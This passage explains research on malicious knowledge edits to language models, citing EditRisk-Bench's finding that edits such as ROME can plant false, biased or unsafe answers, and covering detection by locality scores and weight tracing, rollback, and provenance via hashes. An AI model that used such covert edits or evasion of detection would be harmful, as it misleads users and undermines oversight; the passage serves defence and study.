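An editing method works equally well for someone who has no right to choose what the edit says. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether malicious edits could make models give false, biased or unsafe answers. The test included questions that require several steps, because a planted falsehood can affect conclusions that don't mention it. The edits often succeeded. The paper also cites earlier work in which a few edits made a model more biased or weakened its safety training.

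Mao and colleagues warn that such edits are hard to detect because they largely preserve a model's general abilities, but their own locality scores suggest that detection is easier in some cases. After edits with ROME, locality was between 41% and 50% on the three models tested. Another method, whose edits had almost no effect, scored about 95% on the same test, so the low scores probably reflect damage from ROME. A user might miss this damage by testing only general skills, but would have a good chance of noticing it by comparing the edited model's answers with the original's.

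Researchers have also proposed detecting edits from a model's weights, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* does for ROME. A ROME edit leaves a regular pattern in the weights, but falsehoods planted by ordinary fine-tuning or through the prompt do not leave this pattern, so a model may still be unsafe even if no edit is detected.

The simplest way to reverse a malicious edit is to restore a trusted copy of the weights. This works for any kind of edit, but it also removes legitimate corrections made since that copy was saved. Edits stored in a separate memory are easier to undo one at a time.

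Provenance, a reliable record of where a model came from and who changed it, helps users avoid altered copies. A developer who publishes weights can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Users compute the code again after downloading, and if the result differs, the file has changed. Users can't tell from the hash whether the developer's own edits were justified. To make that possible to check, the developer would have to record who requested each edit, when and on what evidence, and let outsiders inspect the record.
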